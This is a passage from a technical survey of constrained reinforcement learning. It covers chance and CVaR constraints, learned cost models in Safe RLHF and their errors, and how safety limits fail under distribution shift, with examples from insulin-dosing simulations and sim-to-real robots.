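Two methods from 2026 target costs between the average and the worst case. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a chance constraint. The value at risk is the cost that only a share ε of episodes exceed, so keeping it below the limit means that at most a share ε of episodes exceed the limit.

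The direct approach is to count violations, giving each episode a cost of 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. CPO can then limit the average of these costs. But if violations are rare, most episodes contain no information about how to avoid them. Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost instead, which every episode helps to estimate. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance constraint holds for any distribution of costs if

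μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

When ε is 10%, the square root is 3, so the limit must be at least three standard deviations above the mean. In the two-policy example, this allows the agent to use A in only 2.6% of episodes, for a reward of 4.15. The chance constraint itself allows 10%, for a reward of 4.6. The inequality is so conservative because it must hold for every possible distribution.

The algorithm, VaR-CPO, adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that the squared episode cost becomes a sum over steps. It then uses a CPO update. If the mean cost is above the limit, the inequality no longer applies, and VaR-CPO constrains the mean until it is back below the limit.

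Tangri and Calliess tested VaR-CPO on a frozen-lake task where each snow tile costs 2 and each ice tile costs 0.5, plus 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10% of the time. Ice has a lower average cost, at 1.5 per tile. But the constraint allowed at most 5% of episodes to cost more than 15, and on a route of six ice tiles, the agent would slip at least twice in about 11% of episodes, for a total of 23 or more. Six snow tiles always cost 12. The agent trained with CPO, which limits the average cost, crossed the ice. CPPO, which limits CVaR, satisfied the constraint on average but still had violations. Only the agent trained with VaR-CPO switched entirely to snow.

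In a second test, a four-legged robot had a limited battery and was allowed to drain it in at most 10% of episodes. With a large battery, the robot never drained it while training with VaR-CPO, but sometimes did with CPO and CPPO. Avoiding all failures during training is valuable when failures are expensive. But the robot may have given up speed unnecessarily to be safer than the 10% limit required.

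Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, limit CVaR. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, has a cost critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost instead of its mean. The policy receives a penalty for the average of the highest predicted costs. The multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of recent episode costs − d)).

This is the standard multiplier update with CVaR in place of the mean. The update uses the costs of real episodes, so the penalty still rises if the critic underestimates the risk. The "Langevin" part adds noise to the training of several reward critics to keep their estimates from becoming too similar.

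SL-SAC's mean cost was below the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested and was the lowest of six methods on seven of them, including one tie. On four tasks, it also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On others, its return was much lower than a competitor's. On PointCircle, for example, its return was 46.7 at a cost of 19.2, while a standard Lagrangian method had a return of 69.6 at a cost of 4.0.

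The comparison reports only mean costs, so it does not show directly whether SL-SAC controls costs in the worst episodes. A test with different values of ε shows more about the effect of the constraint. With ε = 1, which limits the ordinary average, costs often fluctuated around the limit or exceeded it during training. Smaller values of ε lowered the average cost, and returns stayed competitive.

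### What stricter limits cost

Rare events are hard to estimate. If ε is 10%, only three episodes in a batch of 30 belong to the worst 10%. If ε is 1%, about three quarters of such batches contain none from the worst 1%. A critic that predicts the distribution can draw on more data, but its errors also matter more in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the typical error of the predicted quantiles. With δ = 2, the bound is 6.3 for ε = 10% and 20 for ε = 1%, and the second is nearly as large as the limit of 25.

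Testing alone cannot establish an almost-sure limit. Sootla and colleagues evaluated each method on 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. Even if all 500 episodes were safe, the true violation rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce the reward as well, though the size of the reduction depends on the task. On Car Goal, Sauté lost little reward by avoiding the forbidden area, presumably because the car could drive around it. In the two-policy example, the extra reward comes from the risky behavior, so ruling that behavior out reduces the reward substantially unless the agent can switch policies within an episode.

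The strictest limits may also be impossible to meet. Castellano and colleagues give a formula for the smallest damage budget with which an agent can safely take action a in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move could cause damage and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million risk of damage needs as much budget as certain damage.

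Suppose a gust of wind has a one in 10,000 chance of pushing a drone into a hazard at each of 1,000 steps, whatever the drone does. About 10% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, the probability of exceeding it is less than one in 10⁵⁰. A chance constraint with ε = 1% would be easy to meet, but no policy satisfies the almost-sure limit, which requires that probability to be zero. Sootla and colleagues avoided this kind of problem in their Safety Gym tests by fixing the position of the forbidden area, because a random layout could have made the task unsolvable.

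Looser constraints can have the same problem. Keswani and colleagues also tested SL-SAC in a driving simulator, with a limit of 0.1 on a cost that counts collisions and driving off the road. Every method ended above the limit, which they attribute to unpredictable traffic. A policy that meets the limit may still exist, but more training would not help if other cars cause enough collisions to exceed it.

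A hard limit becomes meaningful again if the designer can assume a maximum size for the disturbances. A drone might be guaranteed to stay out of a hazard in every episode with winds of up to 10 meters per second, but not in stronger winds.

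## Constraints judged by a learned cost model

In most of the experiments so far, a simulator recorded the cost exactly. No sensor can measure whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so researchers train a second neural network on human judgments and use its scores as the cost. Training then limits the estimated cost, but the real cost may be higher.

Suppose a cost model in the two-policy example correctly estimates policy B's cost as 10 but estimates policy A's as 30 instead of 40. The agent can then use A in 75% of its episodes before the estimated average reaches the limit of 25. With that mix, its mean reward is 8.5 and its real mean cost is 32.5. The multiplier cannot correct the error because it responds to the same estimate.

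*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, separates this kind of underestimate from the older problem of a hazard that the designer left out of the cost. A wrong cost model also differs from training that fails to meet the limit, and from an average cost that is acceptable even though some replies are very harmful. These failures have different remedies.

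### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that score well. If people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment, the reward model learns a trade-off between the two that nobody chose explicitly.

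*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness and was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and each word or word fragment is an action. The policy receives the reward and the cost only when the reply is complete.

Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or harmful using a list of 14 kinds of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With separate rankings, the workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. Their remaining disagreement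 about safety limits how well any model can predict their judgments.

The reward model R uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer reply y to reply y′ as σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a reply scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

Only differences matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. That does no harm in a reward, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues therefore included the safety labels when they trained the cost model C. For a pair in which people ranked y as more harmful than y′, the training loss is

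−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s C(y)) − log σ(s′ C(y′)),

where s and s′ are +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. On test data, the first cost model predicted 74% of the harmlessness rankings and 96% of the safety labels. Its two successors got about 85% of the safety labels right.

### The constraint and its multiplier

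Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce for all possible replies, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] ≤ d.

They set the limit d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two, which amounts to a safety margin. A KL penalty also kept the language model close to the version it started from.

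The policy update is the same as in PPO-Lagrangian, but the multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores and α is the learning rate. The multiplier can never reach zero, but it reacts slowly when it is small. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 points over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.051, but from 0.1 only to 0.1005. If λ falls a long way while the replies are safe, it will be slow to recover when they become harmful.

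### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model generated several replies to each prompt, crowdworkers labeled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to provoke harmful replies (red teaming) and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

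Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the two models' replies directly, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 238 points higher for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons.

These results are stronger evidence than low scores from the cost model would be, because people judged the replies directly. But the same team of crowdworkers also labeled the training data, using the same list of harms, and some evaluation prompts came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts. So the results show only that the method works for listed harms and familiar kinds of prompts.

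To isolate the effect of the learned multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than the learned multiplier in evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-4.

In theory, the right fixed weight should do as well as the learned multiplier, because the KL penalty breaks the kind of tie that makes fixed penalties fail in the two-policy example. The learned multiplier probably did better because it reached a good weight without a search, or because changing the weight during training helps.

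Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier λ alongside the moving average of the cost for the first round. They explain that λ is smaller when the model meets the limit, so training does not keep reducing harm at the expense of helpfulness. The published plot does not cover the later rounds, when the limit was stricter and the learning rate was four times as high.

### When training misses the limit

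Alternating updates can end with a model whose average cost is over the limit, even when measured by the cost model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates to get a guarantee for the final model.

Chittepu and colleagues instead test the finished model, in the high-confidence version of RLHF described earlier. The model answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores each reply. If the scores have a mean of c and a standard deviation of s, the model passes when

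c + t s/√m ≤ d,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the accepted chance of error. For a 10% chance and many prompts, t is about 1.28. If s were 8, a test on 4,000 prompts would require a mean score at least 0.16 below the limit, and a test on 100 prompts would require about 1.03.

The 10% is the chance of returning a model whose expected score is over the limit, not the share of harmful replies. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent samples from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the mean score is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of prompts. The proof holds even if the cost model is inaccurate, because it covers only the average of the cost model's scores.

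In 30 trials with a 10% chance of error, the procedure never returned a model that was unsafe by this standard. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would catch a bad one. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 9.5%.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared the two methods at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits, while the high-confidence method met all five. They ran only one trial at each limit, so the results don't show how often Safe RLHF fails.

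### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, abandon the multiplier and return to a fixed penalty λ, which applies only to cost above the limit:

maximize J(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

They argue that multiplier methods guarantee feasibility only on average over training, whereas their penalty requires no averaging. In the two-policy example, the score rises until the agent uses A in half of its episodes, then falls if λ is above 0.2. Any such λ therefore selects the even mixture, which an ordinary fixed penalty cannot do.

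Their theorem is that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible magnitude of the reward. They assume in the proof that the expected reward is nonnegative. If it can be as low as −R_max, the penalty has to be twice as large.

The main objection is that the designer still has to tune λ. In theory, a penalty that is larger than necessary does no harm, but with λ = 30, many replies became much less helpful, although the cost model scored every reply as safe. With λ between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues concede that the right penalty depends on the task and that their limit applies only to the average. The guarantee also covers only the exact optimum, which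 training may not reach.

### When the cost model is wrong

Better optimization does not help if the cost scores are wrong. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that an unknown true cost c* determines people's judgments, fits a model c to those judgments, and applies the limit in training to c.

Even the zero point of the cost scale can be arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model for their high-confidence method on comparisons rather than the safety labels. Adding 5 to the cost of every reply would not change how well the cost model fits those comparisons, but it could change whether the model being tested passes. A certificate that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

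Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can distort a cost model even when it also learns from safety labels. In their example, people always rank one safe reply as more harmful than another, which has a cost of −0.9. Five replies give ten comparisons but only five labels, or two comparisons per label. At that ratio, the best-fitting cost for the slightly worse reply is about +0.1, which counts as harmful.

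The published Safe RLHF loss does not have this imbalance, because each comparison includes labels for both replies. With one label per comparison, the same calculation gives a cost of −0.45, which is still safe. The example shows a risk in how the data is weighted and does not prove a flaw in Safe RLHF.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained a cost model on 2,500 replies labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons, then tested all four combinations of cost model and training objective. Human evaluators judged the replies.

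| Cost model | Training objective | Safe replies | Safe and helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Safety labels only | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Safety labels only | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model raised the share of safe replies by 11.3 points, and changing the objective raised it by 6.3. Making both changes raised it by 29.6 points, much more than the separate gains combined. The prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own dataset, which probably favored their cost model. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their own cost model did. The quality and coverage of the labels may matter more than whether the cost model learns from comparisons.

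Pandit and colleagues also report that the Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF replies as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 of them safe. By contrast, a published Safe RLHF cost model marked 91% of Safe RLHF replies as safe in tests reported in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Different prompts alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two groups may have interpreted the scores differently.

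### Underestimating rare, large costs

False alarms make a language model overcautious. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) describe the opposite, more dangerous error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. A cost model learns the order of the costs from comparisons, but a limit on expected cost depends on their average. Real costs often have a heavy tail, because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to hit something else.

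Suppose five episodes have true costs of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 98. A model that gives the last one a cost of 18 ranks all five correctly, but its estimated average cost is 14 instead of 30. The comparison loss does little to correct this, because a gap of 5 points already gives a predicted preference above 99%. Safety labels don't solve the problem either, because they show only which side of the limit an episode is on.

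Li and colleagues tested this in Safety-Gymnasium, where the simulator records the true cost. The next table gives the true mean cost for three agents: one trained on the true cost with PPO-Lagrangian, one trained on a standard preference-based cost model like Safe RLHF's, and one trained on a corrected cost model.

| Task | Limit | True cost | Standard cost model | Corrected cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
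| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

With the standard cost model, the agents met the learned limit but exceeded the real one by 20% to 35%. The errors were smaller on three tasks with speed limits, where the true costs ended between 4.91 and 5.89 against a limit of 5.

The correction changes the loss for unsafe episodes from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), which pushes their costs above δ instead of just above zero. Li and colleagues prove that this produces a heavier upper tail. However, the labels contain no information about how large the worst costs are, so the correction can be too small or too large. In their tests, δ = 0.1 was too small, δ = 2 made the agent overcautious, and δ = 1 worked best.

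Lowering the limit for the standard cost model also reduced the true cost, but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. A designer who has only human labels would not know how far to lower the limit.

The corrected method also collects new labels during policy training and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labeled share. Without the new labels, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit. A cost model trained only on old behavior can therefore become inaccurate as the policy changes.

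Li and colleagues assume error-free labels, which is unrealistic for language, given how often Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers disagreed. In a preliminary test with a small language model, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the win rate for harmlessness was 82.1% with the corrected method and 76.5% with Safe RLHF.

Errors in a cost model can spread when other researchers reuse it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm with the Beaver cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds. That model got about 86% of the safety labels right on its test data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the language model by applying the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes each reply, but it still relies on learned scores.

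### When the average hides harmful replies

A limit on the average cost allows some harmful replies even if the cost model is perfect. Negative costs make the problem worse. A safe step in Safety Gym has a cost of zero, but a learned cost model can give a very safe reply a cost of −10, which offsets a harmful reply with a cost of 5. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make it safer.

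Their method penalizes max(0, C) for each reply, so very safe replies can no longer offset harmful ones. Training Alpaca-7B with it raised the share of replies that the cost model scored as safe to 96%, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF. In a separate evaluation by GPT-4, the shares were 72% for their method and 51% for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so these lower figures do not directly show how many errors the cost model made. The original Alpaca-7B also scored lower in the GPT-4 evaluation, with 24% of its replies judged safe compared with 44% under the cost model.

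Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the trained model's replies from lowest to highest, do the same for a reference model, and compare the two lists rank by rank. In the basic version, the reductions in cost must average at least 10 points across all ranks. Other versions give more weight to the most harmful replies. Increases in cost at some ranks do not offset reductions at others, so the constraint alone does not ensure that the trained model is safer at every rank.

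A version that considers only the highest costs, as CVaR does, produced replies that the cost model scored as safe 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A version with exponentially increasing weights did better and was rated less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

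## Whether limits still hold when conditions change

Even when its cost is measured correctly, a policy that meets its limit in training can exceed it in use. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d applies only to the environment that supplied the training data. With another robot, patient or road, the policy's expected cost changes, and training does not guarantee that it stays at or below d. Researchers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift.

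### One policy in two environments

The expected cost depends on the policy, on where episodes start, and on how the environment responds to each action. The last two enter the equation for the visit frequencies x(s, a) as the starting probabilities μ(s) and the transition probabilities P(s | s′, a′). If either changes, the same policy visits costly states more or less often. In Szepesvári's two-state example, a new mix of starting states was enough to break the limit. New transition probabilities can also break it. A car that learned to brake on dry roads will hit more obstacles on wet ones, even if it chooses the same action as before in every state.

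The trained policy usually can't correct for changed conditions. Engineers normally deploy only the policy network, with fixed parameters and no multiplier, so a higher cost doesn't make its actions more cautious. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception because it keeps updating the multiplier. But its policy learned how to respond to each multiplier value under the old conditions, and those responses may no longer be right.

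Suppose a change in conditions raises policy A's cost by 20%, from 40 to 48, while B's cost stays at 10. The mean cost of the even mixture then rises from 25 to 29. The mean cost of the policy trained to a limit of 22 rises to 25.2, slightly more than the safety margin allows. A margin of 3.2 would have been enough, but the designer would have needed to know the size of the change in advance to choose it.

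A standard result called the simulation lemma bounds how much the expected cost of a fixed policy can change:

|change in J_C| ≤ γ · c_max · TV / (1 − γ)².

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of a single step, and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the next state, taken in the state where they differ most. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and a 1% change in the dynamics (TV = 0.01), the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 99. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound permits almost any change in cost. It guarantees a change of at most 1 unit only if the probabilities differ by no more than about 0.01%.

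Part of that 99 comes from a loose proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual argument adds a fresh 1% error at every step, even after the errors add up to more than the whole probability. They derive the exact worst case:

c_max · [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − TV))],

which is about 49.7 with the same numbers. A mirror image of their own example reaches this value. Imagine a robot that always stays upright in training, at no cost. In use, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and once it has fallen it can't get up and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 49.7, which is twice a limit of 25.

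The same 1% matters far less if the robot can get up again. If it has a 1% chance of being on the ground at each later step, whether or not it fell just before, the expected cost rises by only 0.99. The damage from a small shift depends mostly on whether its effects last, which can't be determined from the size of the shift.

### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Diabetes treatment is a demanding test because patients respond differently to insulin and a controller can't observe the differences directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

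The cost grows with the distance outside this range, and it grows faster below the range because low glucose is the more immediate danger. If glucose is steady, a reading 10 mg/dL below the floor adds 0.53 to the cost per five-minute step, while one 50 mg/dL above the ceiling adds 0.35. The training limit was a total cost of 100.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms for diabetes treatment. Seven appear in earlier sections, and the eighth, CRPO, alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. The patients were children, adolescents and adults, and each age group included type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. In each group, a policy trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. It then managed treatment for nine new patients for seven days each, with no further training.

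The table gives averages over all groups and three random seeds, without the shield that the paper also tests. Time in range is the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, reaching 7.7 at 70 and at 180 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
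|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on unseen patients than on training patients for seven of the algorithms. Under CPO, time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. All seven algorithms meet both requirements on average for the training patients but fail both for the unseen patients. PCPO had already failed in training, so its slightly better result on unseen patients means little.

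The longer test doesn't explain the drop, because the scores for the training patients also cover seven days. The choice of algorithm also made little difference, as all seven scored within 4 points of one another on unseen patients. The drop occurred even though the simulator rejects insulin doses when measured glucose is below 70 and allows at most eight doses a day.

Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient per group to represent a setting with little patient data. This is a severe test, because a developer with ten virtual patients would normally train on several. The training patients may also have been easier to control than the others. If so, even policies trained on the other patients would have scored below 87%, and part of the gap would reflect harder patients rather than a failure to generalize.

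All the patients are simulated, and they follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's checks. Real patients skip meals and forget doses, which would shift conditions further.

The table also reports clinical outcomes instead of the cost that the algorithms were trying to limit. By the paper's cost formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would have a total cost just under 100, within the training limit, but would spend no time in the target glucose range. The results are therefore good evidence that treatment became less safe for new patients, but they don't show how far the cost exceeded its limit, or whether it did so for every algorithm.

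### Training on varied conditions

An obvious remedy is to train on multiple versions of the environment. Robotics researchers routinely do this and call it domain randomization. They vary properties such as friction and mass in the simulator so that the policy learns to cope with a range of robots and surfaces. With a cost limit, the usual approach requires the average cost over all the simulated versions to be at most d.

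As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested whether policies trained entirely in simulation stay within the limit on two real machines, a fast remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Each policy ran in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the race car, they also often overshot the target and earned less reward than a more cautious policy.

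These trials are few, but unlike the diabetes results, they measure the constraint used in training. As and colleagues also ran six tests that used a second simulator in place of the real world. Policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the limit in all six, as did policies trained on a single version.

Averaging is part of the problem. Suppose policy A in the two-policy example has a cost of 32, 40 or 48, with equal probability, and the limit is still 25. The table compares five ways to choose how often to use A.

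| Method | Share of A | Mean reward | Mean cost if A costs 32 | Mean cost if A costs 40 | Mean cost if A costs 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with A at 40 | 50% | 7 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Train with A at 40 and a limit of 22 | 40% | 6.4 | 18.8 | 22 | 25.2 |
| Train on all three, limit the average | 50% | 7 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Train on all three, limit the worst case | 39.5% | 6.37 | 18.7 | 21.8 | 25 |
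| Adapt to the actual cost | 39.5% to 68% | 7.15 on average | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Domain randomization, in the third row, gives the same policy as training at a cost of 40, because low costs in one version offset high costs in another. The constraint therefore doesn't require the policy to be safe in every version. Varied training can still help a neural network in ways this example leaves out, for instance by teaching a robot to brake earlier when it senses that it is slipping.

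The simulations may also share an error. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent makes a single choice. In every simulation, the riskier action has a 51% chance of leading to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. The other action has a 50% chance. In reality, both chances are one percentage point higher. With γ = 0.99, the riskier action has an expected cost of 50.5 in simulation and 51.5 in reality. If the limit is 50.5, the agent takes the riskier action because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, but the action exceeds the limit in reality. Changing the mix of simulations can't prevent this because they are all wrong in the same direction. Even a tiny error is enough, since constrained training leaves the policy exactly on the limit.

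### Limiting the worst case

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, a collection of transition models that the policy might meet, and requires the limit to hold in each of them:

maximize over π the minimum over P of J(π, P), subject to J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in the set.

In the two-policy example, this means assuming that A costs 48. The agent can then use A in 39.5% of its episodes, for a reward of 6.37 instead of 7. If A actually costs 40, the policy leaves 3.2 units of permitted cost unused. In exchange for the lower reward, the policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the true model is in the set.

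The set must therefore be wide enough to contain the real environment, but a wide set can make every policy infeasible. For example, a set that allows up to 1% of the next-state probability to go anywhere includes a version of the environment in which the robot falls and can't get up. The worst-case cost is then 49.7, even for a policy that never falls in training, so that policy is infeasible under a limit of 25. If every policy carries the same risk, the problem has no solution. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a primal-dual method for sets of this kind and proves that it converges to a feasible solution, provided one exists.

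Most of the theory also assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains that in a rectangular set, the worst transition probabilities can be chosen independently for every state and action. This makes the worst case easier to compute, but the set then includes environments that could never exist. A delivery robot's load may be heavy or light, but a rectangular set allows it to be heavy whenever the robot needs to stop and light whenever a gust of wind hits. A policy that prepares for such combinations gives up reward for protection it doesn't need.

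Ordinary constrained algorithms don't directly extend to changed conditions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) note that the environment model that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost, and that both can change whenever the policy does. Earlier deep learning methods estimated the worst-case value and then applied a standard policy update, which might not improve the worst case.

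With several transition models, the duality gap may also no longer be zero. In an ordinary CMDP, for any mixture of two policies, some memoryless policy has the same mean reward and cost. When there are several models, a memoryless policy that matches the mixture in one model may not match it in another.

The algorithm that Sun and colleagues propose resembles PCPO. (Its abbreviation is RCPO, but it is unrelated to the method of Tessler and colleagues.) Each update has three parts:

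1. The algorithm searches the uncertainty set for the transition model in which the current policy earns the least reward.
2. It takes a trust-region step that improves the policy in that model.
3. It projects the result back to policies that should satisfy the constraint in the worst model for the constraint.

The algorithm doesn't know the worst models for the new policy in advance, so it uses those for the current policy and relies on the trust region to keep the difference small. Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the change in worst-case reward and on the worst-case violation at every update. In large problems, however, the algorithm has to learn to find the worst model, and if it misses that model, it underestimates the cost it is meant to limit.

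The same approach can cover errors in what the agent observes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sets a minimum for the return under the worst small disturbance of the sensor readings. A learned multiplier gives more weight to robustness when the estimated return is below that minimum. This protects the agent's performance against sensor noise up to a chosen size, but not against changes in the dynamics. A minimum return also limits harm only if harm lowers the return.

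### Charging for uncertainty

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization but adds a charge wherever the simulator seems unreliable. It rests on a bound of this form:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average simulation error.

The error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L measures how quickly the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. This bound averages the error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation, whereas the simulation lemma uses the largest error in any state. A policy can therefore tighten the bound by avoiding states and actions where the simulator is likely to be wrong.

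Nobody can measure the real error without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore uses the disagreement between simulations as a stand-in:

1. At each step, it simulates the chosen action in several versions of the environment with different physical properties.
2. It calculates the variance of each component of the predicted next state and adds up the variances.
3. It multiplies the sum by a weight w and adds the result to the cost of the step.
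4. Any constrained algorithm then trains on the increased cost, with the original limit.

If four versions predict the robot's next position as 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, the variance is 0.01, and a weight of 10 adds a penalty of 0.1 to the cost. If all the predictions are the same, the cost doesn't change. The penalty acts as a safety margin that is wider in uncertain situations than in familiar ones.

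SPiDR met the limit on both real robots and in all six simulated tests. With SPiDR, the Go1 lost about as much reward when moved from simulation to reality as it did with plain domain randomization, and it completed every trial without falling. With the default settings of RAMU, an earlier robust method, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR's extra simulations added little to the training time. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of versions simulated per step, eight were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

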